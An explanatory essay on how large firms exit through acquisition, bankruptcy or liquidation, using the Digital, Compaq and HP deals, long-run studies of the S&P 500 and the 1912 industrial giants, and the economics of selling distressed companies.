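# How large firms end: acquisition, bankruptcy and what they mean for accumulated power

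## What it means for a large firm to exit

In economics and business history, a firm exits when it disappears as an independent company. Di Guilmi, Gaffeo and Gallegati (2003), in *Bankruptcy as an exit mechanism for systems with a variable number*, sort exits into three groups: voluntary exit, for instance when a founder retires; merger or acquisition; and bankruptcy, which they define as the inability to pay debts as they fall due. In a bankruptcy, a court may oversee the firm's break-up to pay its lenders. In the data behind *The mortality of companies*, a study of firms with publicly traded shares, mergers and acquisitions account for most exits. The word "death" fits these exits worst, because when a competitor buys a firm, most of the factories, patents, contracts and staff are still there the next day under a new owner.

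### The company and the people with a stake in it

A company is a legal person. It owns property, signs contracts, borrows and goes to court in its own name, and it continues to exist when its founder dies or its shares change hands. According to *Chapter 11*, the U.S. Courts' guide to business reorganization, a corporation exists apart from its stockholders, so its bankruptcy puts at risk only what they invested in its stock, not their houses or savings.

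Shareholders elect the directors, vote on whether to sell the company, and own whatever remains after everyone else has been paid. Creditors have fixed claims, which the company must pay before shareholders receive anything. They include banks, bondholders, suppliers with unpaid invoices, and employees with unpaid wages. Some creditors hold security, meaning a right to particular assets if the company defaults.

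Managers run a company for its shareholders, but an exit can treat the two groups very differently. Digital Equipment Corporation's *Special Meeting of Stockholders* (1998), which the American computer maker sent out before the vote on its sale, lists about $6.45 million in severance for the chief executive if he lost his job because of the takeover. Four other executives stood to receive between $1.45 million and $1.7 million each. Only holders of the common stock, not staff, could vote on the sale.

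### Four endings that share a name

Writers on corporate mortality use "death" for at least four different events.

The mildest form of exit is leaving a ranking or an index. The FTSE 100 lists the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, and a company can fall off it just because others grew faster. *On the Mortality of Companies* compares the 1984 list with the 2021 list and finds 53 of the original names missing. It counts takeovers and mergers as deaths, along with bankruptcies, but cautions that a takeover may be less like a bankruptcy than like a caterpillar's change into a butterfly.

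Delisting is the removal of a firm's shares from a stock exchange. It changes where people can trade the shares but need not change the firm's operations. According to *Bankruptcy for a Public Company*, a bulletin from the SEC, the American securities regulator, bankrupt companies generally fail the listing standards of the big exchanges, but their shares may continue to trade in the less regulated over-the-counter markets. Reeves and Püschel, writing for the Boston Consulting Group, use delisting to measure corporate lifespan. They followed 35,000 companies listed in the United States since 1950, defined a company's life as the time its shares were publicly traded, and described every departure as perishing, whether the cause was liquidation or a sale at a good price.

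Exit can also mean the end of the legal company, which happens when its owners or a court dissolve it, or when it merges into another company and the law recognizes only the survivor. A business can outlast the company that owned it, and a company that has sold everything it ran may continue to exist for years with little more than a name, a bank account and a few lawsuits.

Most people picture a firm's exit as the end of its operations. The US Census Bureau uses this sense in its official statistics, counting a firm as dead only when the firm and all its establishments cease all operations. The bureau defines an establishment as a single fixed place of work, and a firm as all the establishments under one parent's operational control. It does not count legal entities that disappear through merger or acquisition as exits. Its figures therefore measure something different from those of Reeves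 and Püschel, and acquisitions account for most of the gap.

### The routes out

In a merger, two companies become one. Shareholders of the company that disappears receive cash, shares in the surviving company, or a mixture. Its property, contracts and debts pass to the surviving company automatically by law, so no one has to sign each of them over. Jobs pass too, at first, but the surviving company rarely keeps both head offices or both payroll departments.

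An acquisition leaves the two companies legally distinct and puts one under the control of the other. The buyer usually purchases the target's shares, so the target becomes a subsidiary and still owes its own debts. A buyer can instead purchase only selected assets, in which case the selling company keeps the money and most of its old obligations. Either way, the buyer decides afterwards what to keep running, and sometimes it keeps nothing. Compaq, the personal-computer maker from Houston, bought a manufacturer of network hubs and switches in 1995. Three years later, according to its 1998 annual report, Compaq closed the factory, discontinued the products, abandoned the technology and wrote off $74 million. For the factory's workers, the result was much like a liquidation, although no bankruptcy court was involved.

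Going private is an acquisition in which the buyer takes the company's shares off the public market. The buyer is often an investment fund, sometimes together with the company's own managers. The public shareholders receive cash and no longer own part of the company. The deal does not immediately change the company's assets or jobs, but it often increases its debts, because such buyers commonly borrow much of the price and make the company responsible for the loans. The company no longer appears in counts of listed companies, though its customers may not notice any change.

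Bankruptcy is a court process with widely varying outcomes. American law offers companies two main forms, named after chapters of the Bankruptcy Code. Companies that want to reorganize usually use Chapter 11. Filing halts lawsuits, foreclosures and debt collection. Management normally stays in place and keeps the business open, and an outside trustee is rarely appointed, according to the U.S. Courts guide. For the first 120 days only the company may propose a plan, a period the court can extend to 18 months. Creditors whose claims the plan would cut then vote in classes. A class accepts the plan if creditors holding at least two-thirds of the money owed and more than half of the claims by number vote in favour. Before confirming the plan, the judge must find that liquidation or another reorganization is unlikely to follow. Confirmation replaces most of the company's earlier debts with the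 obligations in the plan.

Shareholders lose the company in such a case. A reorganization plan often cancels the existing stock, and according to the SEC bulletin, creditors usually receive the new shares in settlement of what the company owed them. The company may then resume all or part of its operations under these new owners, with whatever plants and jobs the plan leaves in place. Di Guilmi and colleagues write of "bankruptcy, and therefore exit". Equating the two may cause little error for the small firms that dominate their European data, but it is wrong often enough for large American companies to distort a count of exits.

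A bankruptcy can also end in a sale of the whole business. *What a Corporate Bankruptcy Means for Shareholders*, from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes the usual method, a "Section 363 sale", which needs the court's approval. The buyer gets a working business, generally free of the old debts, and decides which employees to take on. The creditors share the proceeds, and typically nothing remains for the stockholders. The event may appear in statistics as a bankruptcy, an acquisition or both.

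In a liquidation, the firm stops operating and its assets are sold, often piece by piece. Under Chapter 7, a court-appointed trustee sells the assets and pays secured lenders first, then unsecured lenders, then preferred stockholders, and finally common stockholders. The jobs end, but the machines, buildings and patents go to new owners. A firm can also liquidate outside Chapter 7. A solvent company can wind itself up without a bankruptcy, and Chapter 11 permits a plan to liquidate, so the chapter a firm files under is a poor guide to whether its business survives. According to Fox Business' *What Is Corporate Bankruptcy?*, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed under Chapter 11 and ended up liquidating.

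### Digital, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard

Two deals in the computer industry, four years apart, show how much depends on what one counts.

Digital Equipment Corporation, founded in 1957, was once the world's third-largest computer maker. By January 1998, when it agreed to be bought by Compaq, it had cut its workforce to half its mid-1980s size, and three months earlier it had sold its Alpha microchip manufacturing to Intel for $1.5 billion, according to Deseret News' *Compaq to buy Digital Equipment Corp*. Much of Digital was therefore gone before the company exited. It was still solvent, with revenue of $13 billion and a modest profit in its 1997 fiscal year, after a loss of more than $2 billion three years before.

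Compaq acquired Digital Equipment Corporation through an odd but common legal structure. Compaq set up a shell company, Compaq Merger, Inc., which merged into Digital. Digital survived as a wholly owned subsidiary, and only the shell ceased to exist as a legal person. Each common share of Digital was converted into $30 in cash and 0.945 of a Compaq share, which left Digital's former common shareholders with roughly 9 percent of Compaq. Shareholders approved the deal on June 11, 1998, and it took effect the same day, according to the press release preserved in Tech Insider's *Digital Shareholders Approve Acquisition by Compaq* (1998). Digital's common stock left the New York Stock Exchange. Its preferred stock, which had a prior claim to dividends but no vote on the merger, stayed with its owners, who now held shares in a subsidiary.

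Digital's obligations also continued after the acquisition. Compaq spent $788 million buying back Digital's notes and debentures. Two years later it paid the government $4.5 million to settle claims that Digital had inflated its labour costs on a Defense Department contract that ended in 1996. The Justice Department's *Compaq Computer to Pay $4.5 Million for Overcharging Defense Dept* (2000) describes Digital as no longer existing "as an independent entity", which is exact, since Digital's liability remained.

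After buying Digital, Compaq planned to cut about 14,700 jobs there and 5,000 of its own, and to close 13.2 million square feet of offices, warehouses and factories. But Compaq's services revenue rose from $462 million in 1997 to $3.8 billion in 1998, almost entirely because it now owned Digital's service business. In early 1999 it moved AltaVista, Digital's internet search engine, into a separate company that it planned to take public.

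In September 2001 Compaq itself agreed to combine with Hewlett-Packard (HP), in a deal worth $25 billion when it was announced and $19 billion when it closed, according to AccessWDUN. HP's shareholders approved it by only 51.4 percent to 48.6. New Zealand's competition authority, the Commerce Commission (2002), described a familiar structure in which Compaq would merge with a newly formed HP subsidiary and become wholly owned by HP. The deal closed on May 3, 2002. Compaq's shareholders received 0.6325 of an HP share for each Compaq share, and Compaq's stock stopped trading on the exchange, according to a shareholder guide that HP Alumni have kept online. Some 63,000 Compaq employees joined HP's 85,000, and eWeek's *Compaq Shareholders Approve HP Deal* (2002) reported a warning that about 15,000 jobs across the two companies would be cut.

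Counting departures from the stock exchange gives two firm deaths, Digital in 1998 and Compaq in 2002, or three with Tandem Computers, which Compaq had bought in 1997. Under the Census Bureau's rule, the acquisitions of Digital and Compaq caused no firm deaths. Neither company ceased to exist as a legal person on the day it lost its independence.

Counting surviving operations gives yet another result, because it tracks each part of a firm separately. By early 1999 Digital's chip-making had gone to Intel, its service business was inside Compaq, and AltaVista was a separate company owned by Compaq, so at least three of Digital's businesses were still operating. This count leaves out the closed buildings and the thousands of people who had lost their jobs. For power, the most important change may be the drop in the number of independent boards, which none of these counts was designed to measure.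 In 1996 Tandem, Digital, Compaq and HP each had their own board of directors, and by the summer of 2002 a single board had authority over what was left of all four.

### Routines

Much of what a large firm can do is not written down. Economists use the word "routines" for the repeated ways of working that hold an organization's know-how, such as how a repair team traces a fault in a customer's machine, who may approve a discount, and what engineers check before they release software. A routine is hard to sell separately because it involves several people who each know their own part and rely on the others to know theirs. A contract can transfer a patent or a warehouse, but a routine passes to a new owner only if enough of those people keep working together in much the same way. In the second half of 1998, Compaq was merging two sales forces, two service organizations and two sets of internal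 information systems, and in each case somebody had to decide whose way of working would continue.

Two claims about power depend on how firms end. The first is that firms can accumulate only so much power, because every firm eventually dies and stops gathering resources. The second is a forecast that organizations in which AI systems make most of the management decisions and do most of the work would merge instead of dying, and so keep what each had built up.

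## How often large firms are acquired, and how often they fail

Both of these claims depend on how many large firms exit by each route. Bankruptcy followed by closure scatters what a firm has accumulated, while acquisition transfers its assets largely intact. Acquisition is the most common route in every count that separates them, but its share of exits ranges from 45 to about 80 percent. Much of that variation comes from how researchers defined an exit and how they treated companies whose fate was unclear.

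### Listed companies of all sizes

The broadest count comes from *The mortality of companies*, which covers 26,561 companies whose shares traded in North America at some time between 1950 and 2009. It uses data from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, and counts a company as dying in the year it stops reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1 percent of these deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5 percent, liquidation for 3.5 percent, going private for 2.8 percent, and a few rare categories for about 1 percent.

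Recorded acquisitions outnumber recorded bankruptcies ten to one. But 28.0 percent of the deaths are labeled "other" and 15.2 percent "unlisted", so the cause is unclear for more than four in ten. The true share of acquisitions could be anywhere from 45 percent, if none of those companies found a buyer, to 88 percent, if all of them did.

Leaving both groups out gives 79 percent, but this assumes that the unexplained companies ended the same way as the explained ones. That assumption is hard to defend, because a sale leaves a clear record, with a buyer, a price and a date, while a small company that is delisted and stops filing accounts leaves much less. The unexplained companies therefore probably failed more often than the explained ones.

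The percentages also mainly describe the years after 1975, because very few companies in the database die before then. This suggests that the early records favour survivors.

Mauboussin and Callahan (2023), in *Birth, Death, and Wealth Creation*, instead count a company as dead when its shares stop trading on a public exchange. Writing for Counterpoint Global, an investment group at Morgan Stanley, they extended a data series built by the finance professors Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz. They found that 58 percent of American delistings from 1976 to 2022 were due to mergers, 39 percent were for "cause" and 3 percent were voluntary.

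An exchange removes a company for cause when the company files for bankruptcy or falls short of the exchange's own standards. The New York Stock Exchange requires a share price of at least $1, at least 400 shareholders, a market value of at least $15 million and up-to-date filings with the SEC. A company delisted for missing one of these standards can stay in business, and if another firm later buys it, that acquisition will not appear among the delistings.

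Mauboussin and Callahan estimate that bankruptcies of large public companies, those with assets of at least $355 million in 2022 dollars, make up about three-quarters of delistings for cause. Their other figures rule this out. If 5,000 companies were listed in a typical year, which is roughly right for the period, their average merger rate of 4.6 percent a year gives about 10,800 mergers over the 47 years. The 58-to-39 split between mergers and delistings for cause then gives about 7,300 delistings for cause, and three-quarters of that is about 5,500 large bankruptcies. But their chart of such bankruptcies starts in 1980 and never goes above 100 in a year, so the total cannot exceed 4,300. In the Compustat data, bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8 percent of deaths. The two sources are consistent if many of the companies that exchanges removed for cause are in Compustat's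 "other" and "unlisted" groups, though this can't be confirmed from either source.

Delistings classed as mergers include buyouts by investment funds, which made up less than 2 percent of them between 1977 and 2000 and have made up more than 20 percent since. A buyout ends a company's independence but need not combine two businesses, so the merger figure overstates how often one company absorbs another the way Compaq absorbed Digital.

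The balance between mergers and other delistings also varies with the state of the stock market when a company lists. Mauboussin and Callahan cite a study comparing companies that listed in "hot" markets, when many firms were going public and investors were keen, with those that listed in "cold" ones. Within five years, 41 percent of the hot-market companies had delisted, against 30 percent of the cold-market ones. Mergers accounted for 60 percent of the delistings in the first group and 70 percent in the second. That works out to about 25 percent of all hot-market companies and 21 percent of cold-market ones leaving through mergers, and about 16 percent and 9 percent leaving in other ways. Most of the gap in delisting rates therefore came from companies that left without a buyer.

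### Large companies

Both counts include many small companies. In 1996, when the number of American listings peaked, the smallest 56 percent of listed companies made up 2 percent of the market's value, according to Mauboussin and Callahan. A better way to study large firms is to list companies that were large at a given date and trace what became of each.

The S&P 500 index began in March 1957 with 425 industrial companies, 25 railroads, 50 utilities and no banks. Together these companies made up about 85 percent of the value of all stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. In *Long-Term Returns on the Original S&P 500 Companies*, Siegel and Schwartz (2006) traced them to the end of 2003 to measure how an investor who kept the original shares would have done. By their count, 125 companies remained intact, though some had changed their names. Another 74 had gone private, and 30 had gone bankrupt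 or passed into state ownership.

That leaves 271. Other firms may well have absorbed all of them, although Siegel and Schwartz never say so. Their diagram of the original companies' fates shows only 92 "merged companies", but these appear to be the acquirers. The 92, the 125 survivors and 11 companies that went private and later sold shares to the public again add up to 228, the number of different companies whose stock a patient investor would have ended up holding. This largely reconciles the 92 with the 271, because one acquirer can absorb several firms. For example, General Foods, National Dairy Products, Standard Brands and Thatcher Glass, all members of the original index, ended up inside Philip Morris, itself an original member and one of the 125 survivors.

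The figure of 271 absorbed companies is best treated as an estimate, partly because some companies took more than one route. Dr Pepper went private in 1984, returned to the stock market in 1993 as part of Dr Pepper Seven Up, and became part of Cadbury Schweppes in 1995, so it could reasonably count as private or as absorbed. The 271 is also a remainder, so it would include any company that fits no other category, such as a solvent one that wound itself up. The estimate is still fairly reliable, because the 271 make up 72 percent of the 375 companies that exited, and 84 of them would have to belong elsewhere before absorption fell below half.

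Including the 74 companies that went private raises the share to 92 percent. Bankruptcy and nationalization account for the other 8 percent. Five of the 125 survivors were in bankruptcy proceedings at the end of 2003, so a few more may have failed later.

### The giants of 1912

The business historian Leslie Hannah studied a much longer period in *Marshall's "Trees" and the Global "Forest"* (1999), following the world's hundred largest mining and manufacturing companies of 1912, ranked by the market value of their shares, to 1995. More than half were American, including the largest, U.S. Steel, which had 221,025 workers. By 1995, 48 had disappeared and 52 survived in some independent form.

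Hannah also reports that 29 of the hundred went through "bankruptcy or similar", which includes liquidation, bankruptcy protection, nationalization and the extensive break-up of a company. The 29 include both survivors and non-survivors, so adding them to the 48, or subtracting one figure from the other, would be misleading. Texaco, for example, was in bankruptcy protection in 1987 but was still the fifth-best performer of the hundred.

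Hannah's appendix, which gives the fate of each company, lists 39 acquisitions, six nationalizations and three failures. The nationalized firms were three Russian companies in 1917 and three French coal companies in 1945. The failures were the British arms maker Armstrong Whitworth, the American company Central Leather, and Hohenlohe, a German iron and steel firm that broke up between 1921 and 1939. The Belgian-based Lothringer Hüttenverein split into two successors, one of which was sold in 1919, while the other became insolvent in 1992. That makes 49 exits, one more than in Hannah's summary, presumably because of a borderline case. With either total, acquisitions make up about 80 percent of exits.

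About ten of the 29 firms that met with "bankruptcy or similar" ended that way. The other nineteen or so survived it or were acquired afterwards. The German electrical company AEG was one of those acquired. Daimler-Benz bought it out of bankruptcy protection in 1985 but could not turn it around. A count of final exits would list AEG as an acquisition, although it was also a failure for its creditors.

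Few of these giants closed, but many of the other acquisitions also look like slow failures. Hannah compared the price each buyer paid with the company's value in 1912, after adjusting for the general rise in share prices. Only eight of the 39 acquired firms had grown by this measure. Pullman, the railway-car maker, was worth $200 million in 1912 and had shrunk to about a tenth of that size, relative to the market, when Wheelabrator-Frye bought it in 1980.

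Hannah counted companies that were absorbed in a merger but later re-emerged, such as Bayer, as survivors. In the 1920s two huge German combines, IG Farben and Vereinigte Stahlwerke, absorbed half the German companies on Hannah's list of 1912 giants. The combines broke up after the Second World War and several of the old firms reappeared, so more of the 1912 giants existed in 1950 than in 1945. A study ending in 1940 would have correctly recorded these firms as exits by merger, even though some of them existed again ten years later.

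In one count of large firms, dissolution was almost as common as merger or restructuring. The economist Houssiaux traced the hundred largest French companies of 1912 by total assets, and Bruce Kogut reproduces his count in a comment published with Hannah's chapter. The list includes shipping lines, department stores and water companies as well as manufacturers. By 1952, 16 of the companies had merged or restructured, 15 had dissolved, and 69 were unchanged. Eleven of the dissolutions had happened by 1936, so the nationalizations after the Second World War do not explain the pattern. The count is small and the period included two world wars, but it shows that large firms do not always find a buyer.

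In *The long-run dynamics of big firms*, Gospel and Fiedler ranked companies by employment instead of market value, which brings in railways, post offices and other state enterprises. Of the hundred largest employers of about 1907 in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan, sixty-four had gone by 2002. They give no full breakdown of how these firms ended, and they count nationalization among the mergers. They name only three bankruptcies, Armstrong Whitworth and two American railway companies, and add that failing firms usually became targets for acquisition. Their examples of such targets include AEG, the American retailer Montgomery Ward and the tyre maker Firestone.

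### Firms that only dropped down the list

Counting the names missing from an old ranking overstates exit, and three of these lists show by how much.

| Original list | No longer on the list | Had exited | Still independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First S&P 500, 1957 to 2003 (Siegel and Schwartz) | 406 | 375 | 31 |
| 100 largest industrial firms, 1912 to 1995 (Hannah) | 81 | 48 | 33 |
| 100 largest employers, about 1907 to 2002 (Gospel and Fiedler) | 89 | 64 | 25 |

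Four in ten of the companies that dropped off Hannah's list still existed, compared with fewer than one in ten of those that dropped off the S&P 500. This is partly because a list of 500 reaches much further down than a list of 100, so a company can decline more before it drops off.

A company can also drop out of a ranking without shrinking, because the threshold can rise. A company needed 18,996 employees to be among the hundred largest employers around 1907, and 113,000 in 2002. One with a steady workforce of 50,000 would have started in the top half and ended far below the threshold. Gospel and Fiedler found 25 independent companies outside the 2002 ranking, including Exxon, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Prudential, which were all still in business.

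### How the routes compete

The share of exits that are mergers differs from the share of firms that will merge within a given period, such as twenty years. Converting one to the other requires accounting for all types of exit, because a firm can exit only once. If an exchange delists a company in its third year, that company can't also exit by merger in its tenth. The chance that a firm exits by one route therefore also depends on the rates of all the others.

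Suppose that each route takes firms at a constant rate. Write *hᵢ* for the yearly rate of route *i*, and *h* for the sum over all routes. After *t* years:

- share of the original firms that remain = e^(−*ht*)
- share that has left by route *i* = (*hᵢ* / *h*) × (1 − e^(−*ht*))

The second formula takes everyone who has left and divides them among the routes in proportion to the rates.

According to Mauboussin and Callahan, mergers removed an average of 4.6 percent of listed companies a year and made up 58 percent of delistings, so the total delisting rate was 0.046 / 0.58, or about 7.9 percent a year. If that rate stayed constant, about 20 percent of the original companies would still be listed after twenty years (e^(−0.079 × 20)). About 46 percent would have merged (0.58 × 0.80), 31 percent would have been delisted for cause and 2 percent would have left voluntarily.

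At a merger rate of 4.6 percent a year, 60 percent of companies would merge within twenty years if there were no other way out. The share is 46 percent because some companies that would have merged leave another way first. Anything that keeps firms from failing therefore leaves more of them to be bought. If delistings for cause stopped and the annual merger rate stayed the same, the share of companies that merged within twenty years would rise from 46 percent to 59.

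The calculation is rough. It assumes that rates are constant, although mergers come in waves, and that every company faces the same risk, although risk varies at least with size. It also combines an average of yearly merger rates with a split pooled over all 47 years, and the two may not match exactly. Finally, the formula assumes that exits are spread evenly through each year. Compounding once a year instead gives 19 percent still listed, 47 percent merged and 32 percent delisted for cause.

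The assumption of constant rates has some support. *The mortality of companies* reports that the exit rate hardly changes with a company's age, both for mergers and for all other deaths as a group. It estimates the total rate at 5.8 to 9.9 percent a year, depending on the statistical method and the treatment of companies still alive when the data ended. The 7.9 percent here is about in the middle of that range.

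An annual exit rate of 7.9 percent is far too high for large firms. If three-quarters of the original S&P 500 companies exited in just under 47 years, the average rate was about 3.0 percent a year. The same calculation gives 1.1 percent for Gospel and Fiedler's employers and 0.8 percent for Hannah's industrial giants. Hannah's firms were on average 32 years old in 1912 and had already survived a severe shakeout, and he expected that a list drawn up ten years earlier would have shown faster exits.

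If we use the S&P 500 figures in the formula instead, after twenty years about 55 percent of the companies remain, 32 percent have merged into another firm, 9 percent have gone private, and fewer than 4 percent have gone bankrupt or passed into state ownership.

Most of this difference comes from failure. Mergers and buyouts removed about 2.7 percent of S&P 500 companies a year, compared with 4.6 percent of all listed companies. Bankruptcy and nationalization removed about 0.24 percent of S&P 500 companies a year, while delistings for cause removed 3.1 percent of all listed companies, roughly thirteen times as much. The comparison is loose because "cause" covers much more than bankruptcy. Even so, failure rates differ far more than acquisition rates, which may explain why acquisitions make up such a large share of large-firm exits.

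### How far the claim holds

"Most large firms exit by acquisition" is true under some definitions of exit and false under others.

| What counts as an exit | Evidence | Share of exits that were acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of independence | First S&P 500 | 72% absorbed; 92% with buyouts |
| Loss of independence | 100 industrial giants of 1912 | about 80% |
| Loss of independence | 100 largest French companies of 1912 | 52% at most |
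| Leaving the stock exchange | US listed companies of all sizes | 58% with buyouts |
| No longer reporting sales | North American listed companies of all sizes | 45% to 88% |
| Leaving the index | First S&P 500 | 67%; 85% with buyouts |
| Leaving the top hundred | 100 industrial giants of 1912 | 48% |
| End of all operations | Census Bureau rule | none, by definition |

The claim is strongest when a firm's end is defined as loss of independence, which is also the definition that matters most for power. On two good lists, 70 percent or more of the companies lost their independence. On the French list, however, at most 52 percent did, since some of the 16 companies listed as "merged or restructured" may only have restructured.

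The evidence on delistings and on companies that stop reporting sales covers firms of every size, and small firms probably lower the share of acquisitions. Whether the claim holds for departures from a ranking depends on how long the ranking is. In Hannah's top hundred, acquisitions account for just under half of departures, because so many of the missing companies had only been overtaken in size. The claim cannot be true under the Census Bureau's rule, which excludes acquisitions.

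Even a firm's independence can be hard to judge. American Car and Foundry, a maker of railway cars, is on both long lists. Hannah records it as acquired because the investor Carl Icahn bought it in 1984. Gospel and Fiedler found it in 2002 under the name ACF Industries and counted it as an independent survivor.

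## Why a large firm is usually sold before it is liquidated

A working business is normally worth more than its separate assets, and a competitor can often increase its value further. Closing a large firm loses that extra value. But shareholders, creditors, managers and buyers would receive different shares of it, so they often disagree about whether to sell, when, and at what price.

### A worked case

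Suppose that a manufacturer's buildings, machines and stock would bring $6 billion in a piecemeal sale. As a working business, with its customers and trained staff, the company is worth $10 billion, which is its going-concern value. To a rival it is worth $12 billion, because the rival would need only one head office and one sales force for both businesses. The company owes $11 billion. Leaving out legal fees and delays, these are the possible results, in billions of dollars:

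| What happens | Creditors receive | Shareholders receive | Rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assets go piecemeal | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Creditors take over the business and keep it running | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The rival pays 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The rival pays 11.5 | 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A sale to the rival creates 2 more in value than keeping the business independent and 6 more than breaking it up. The price determines only who gets that gain. Creditors benefit from any price above 10, but shareholders receive nothing unless the price exceeds 11.

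The rival can pay 11.5 by buying the shares for 0.5 and taking on the debts. Paying 10.5 is harder, because the creditors must accept 0.5 less than the company owes them. Outside court, each creditor has to agree to its own loss, and each would rather the others took the loss instead.

The same sale makes sense for a healthy company. If the manufacturer owed only 3, its shares would be worth 7, and its shareholders would gain from any price above 10 for the whole business. Liquidation is the best choice only if nobody, including the creditors, can get more than 6 out of the running business.

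### Owners who wait and lenders who hurry

Shareholders of a troubled company may turn down even the best offer. Suppose the manufacturer will be worth either 14 or 4 in a year, with equal chances. The average is 9, so waiting destroys value. But shareholders would receive 3 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, an average of 1.5, while the most they could get from the rival today is 1. They therefore do better by waiting, but the creditors' average payment drops to 7.5.

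Managers often have their own reason to delay a sale, since a merged company needs only one chief executive. Severance pay like that promised to Digital's executives can make them more willing to sell. The threat of a takeover can pressure the managers of a solvent company, but few bidders will pay for shares in a company that owes more than it is worth.

Companies can also gain time by renegotiating their debts privately. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in Large Corporate Bankruptcy and Financial Distress* (2025) reports that distressed American firms made a record 46 such deals in 2024 and 27 in the first half of 2025. It also cites a study by the rating agency S&P in which a third of the companies that made these deals filed for bankruptcy between 2017 and early 2025.

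Once a company can't make its payments, its lenders gain influence, and some of them want to sell too early. For example, a bank might hold 8 of the manufacturer's debt, secured on all its assets, when a reorganized business would be worth either 13 or 7 with equal chances. The bank would collect 8 or 7 from a reorganization, an average of 7.5. A quick sale for 8.5 would pay it the full 8, so it would prefer the sale, even though the reorganized business would be worth 10 on average. The other creditors would receive 0.5 from the sale, against an average of 1.5 from the reorganization.

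Evidence from American courts partly supports this account. *Cashing out* (Gilson, Hotchkiss and Osborn, 2015) studied 350 public companies that filed under Chapter 11 between 2002 and 2011. Companies with a larger share of secured debt were more likely to sell assets in bankruptcy as a running business, but not to liquidate them piecemeal. Secured lenders seem to push for cash, and a buyer who wants a working business usually offers the most.

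### Claims that a buyer can leave behind

Now suppose that the manufacturer also faces $4 billion of legal claims over a defective product. A rival that buys the company inherits them. The most it could pay for the shares is then

12 − 11 − 4 = −3.

Even if the rival paid nothing for the company, taking it over would cost the rival 3. Buying only the assets, outside bankruptcy, is also risky. The seller would be left with perhaps 10.5 in cash and 15 of obligations, and its unpaid creditors could ask a court to undo the sale or hold the buyer responsible for what they are owed.

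In a bankruptcy sale under Section 363, the rival can buy the same business free of most of these obligations. If it pays 10.5, it gains 1.5. If the lenders and the people with legal claims all rank equally, they share the 10.5 at 70 cents per dollar owed, so the lenders get 7.7 and the claimants get 2.8. If the lenders hold security over everything, they take the whole 10.5 and the claimants get nothing. The rival therefore has good reason to wait for a bankruptcy filing, or to negotiate a sale in advance that takes effect through the court.

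In the usual procedure, as Gilson and colleagues describe it, the company signs an agreement with a first bidder, known as a stalking horse, and the court sets rules for competing offers. If other bidders appear, an auction follows. Creditors do not formally vote on the sale, but the judge must find that it has a legitimate business purpose and that creditors would recover less without it. The judge can also consider factors besides price. In the 2009 auction of Polaroid's assets, the judge chose the second-highest bidder, which had a better record of managing the brands of bankrupt companies.

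A buyer who waits may lose the auction to another bidder, and customers and staff may leave in the meantime. Lawyers who want a fast sale often compare a bankrupt business to a melting ice cube. Gilson and colleagues tested whether companies likely to lose more value in bankruptcy were sold sooner, and found no support for this with the measures they had.

A buyer that gives up on acquiring a whole company can return for part of it within days of a bankruptcy filing, as Barclays did with Lehman Brothers. One weekend in September 2008, the British bank abandoned its attempt to buy all of Lehman when British regulators would not clear it in time to guarantee Lehman's trading obligations. Lehman filed for bankruptcy that Monday. Within a week, a bankruptcy court had approved the sale of its North American investment-banking business to Barclays, so a large part of Lehman's business kept running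 under another name despite the firm's liquidation.

A Section 363 bankruptcy sale does not always protect the buyer from claims over the seller's conduct. General Motors sold its main business to a new company through such a sale in 2009. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some owners of cars with defective ignition switches pursue claims against the new company, because the old one had not given them proper notice of the sale.

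### Why the buyer can pay more

In *Mergers and Cartels* (1961), the economist Donald Dewey made the classic case that most mergers are a civilized alternative to bankruptcy or voluntary liquidation. He argued that they move assets from falling firms to rising ones and have little to do with market power or economies of scale. In the worked case, a merger saves the 4 that a break-up would destroy, along with the legal costs that the table leaves out.

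Closing a firm also costs money, for instance for severance pay and site cleanup. *Merger Patterns, Costly Exit, and Aggregate Implications* (Ito, 2025), a Bank of Japan study, adds these costs to an economic model of mergers. Weak firms are the most likely to have to pay them, so they have a strong incentive to merge, either as targets or as buyers. The model fits the Japanese data better when it includes exit costs. Lowering those costs can either reduce or increase mergers. In Ito's simulations, cutting them by 1 percent lowers the merger rate by 12.7 percent, but cutting them by 10 percent raises it by 19 percent.

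Dewey's argument does little to explain why the rival values the business at 12 when its present owners can get only 10 from it. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau offered an explanation in *The Q-Theory of Mergers* (2002). Q is a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If a firm's equipment would cost 10 to replace but investors value the firm at 7, its Q is 0.7. The same equipment would be worth 15 to a buyer with a Q of 1.5 that could use it as productively as its own. Firms with a high Q therefore have a reason to buy firms with a low Q instead of building everything new. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that a firm's spending on acquisitions responds to its Q about 2.6 times as strongly as its direct investment does.

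Q-theory covers more cases than Dewey's account, because a firm can have a low Q and still pay its debts easily. The theory's weakness is that Q depends on share prices, so a firm may have a high Q because it is well run or because investors are too optimistic about it. In the second case, its managers can use overpriced shares to buy a company that they will run no better than the previous managers did.

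The evidence on who buys whom only partly fits the theory. In Ito's Japanese data, the typical buyer was more profitable than the median firm in its industry, and the typical target was less profitable. But in the American model that Ito builds on, published by the economist Joel David in 2021, productive buyers tend to choose productive targets, so many deals combine two good firms.

### When the buyers are in trouble too

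Both theories assume that a stronger firm is able to buy. In *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why there can be no such buyer when sellers most need one. Many large firms own specialized assets, such as aircraft or steel mills, which are worth most to competitors. But a fall in demand that ruins one airline also hurts the others, so the best buyers cannot raise the money. Outsiders then buy the assets for less, because they must hire people to run them and worry about overpaying for things they do not understand.

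In the worked case, the rival's offer of 12 disappears, and the best remaining offer might be 8 from an investment fund. Creditors can refuse it and reorganize the business, but they will get their 10 only if somebody finances the company while it recovers.

Todd Pulvino's 1998 study of airlines supports the theory. Airlines short of money got lower prices for used aircraft than their stronger competitors did, and they sold more often to buyers outside the industry, especially in downturns.

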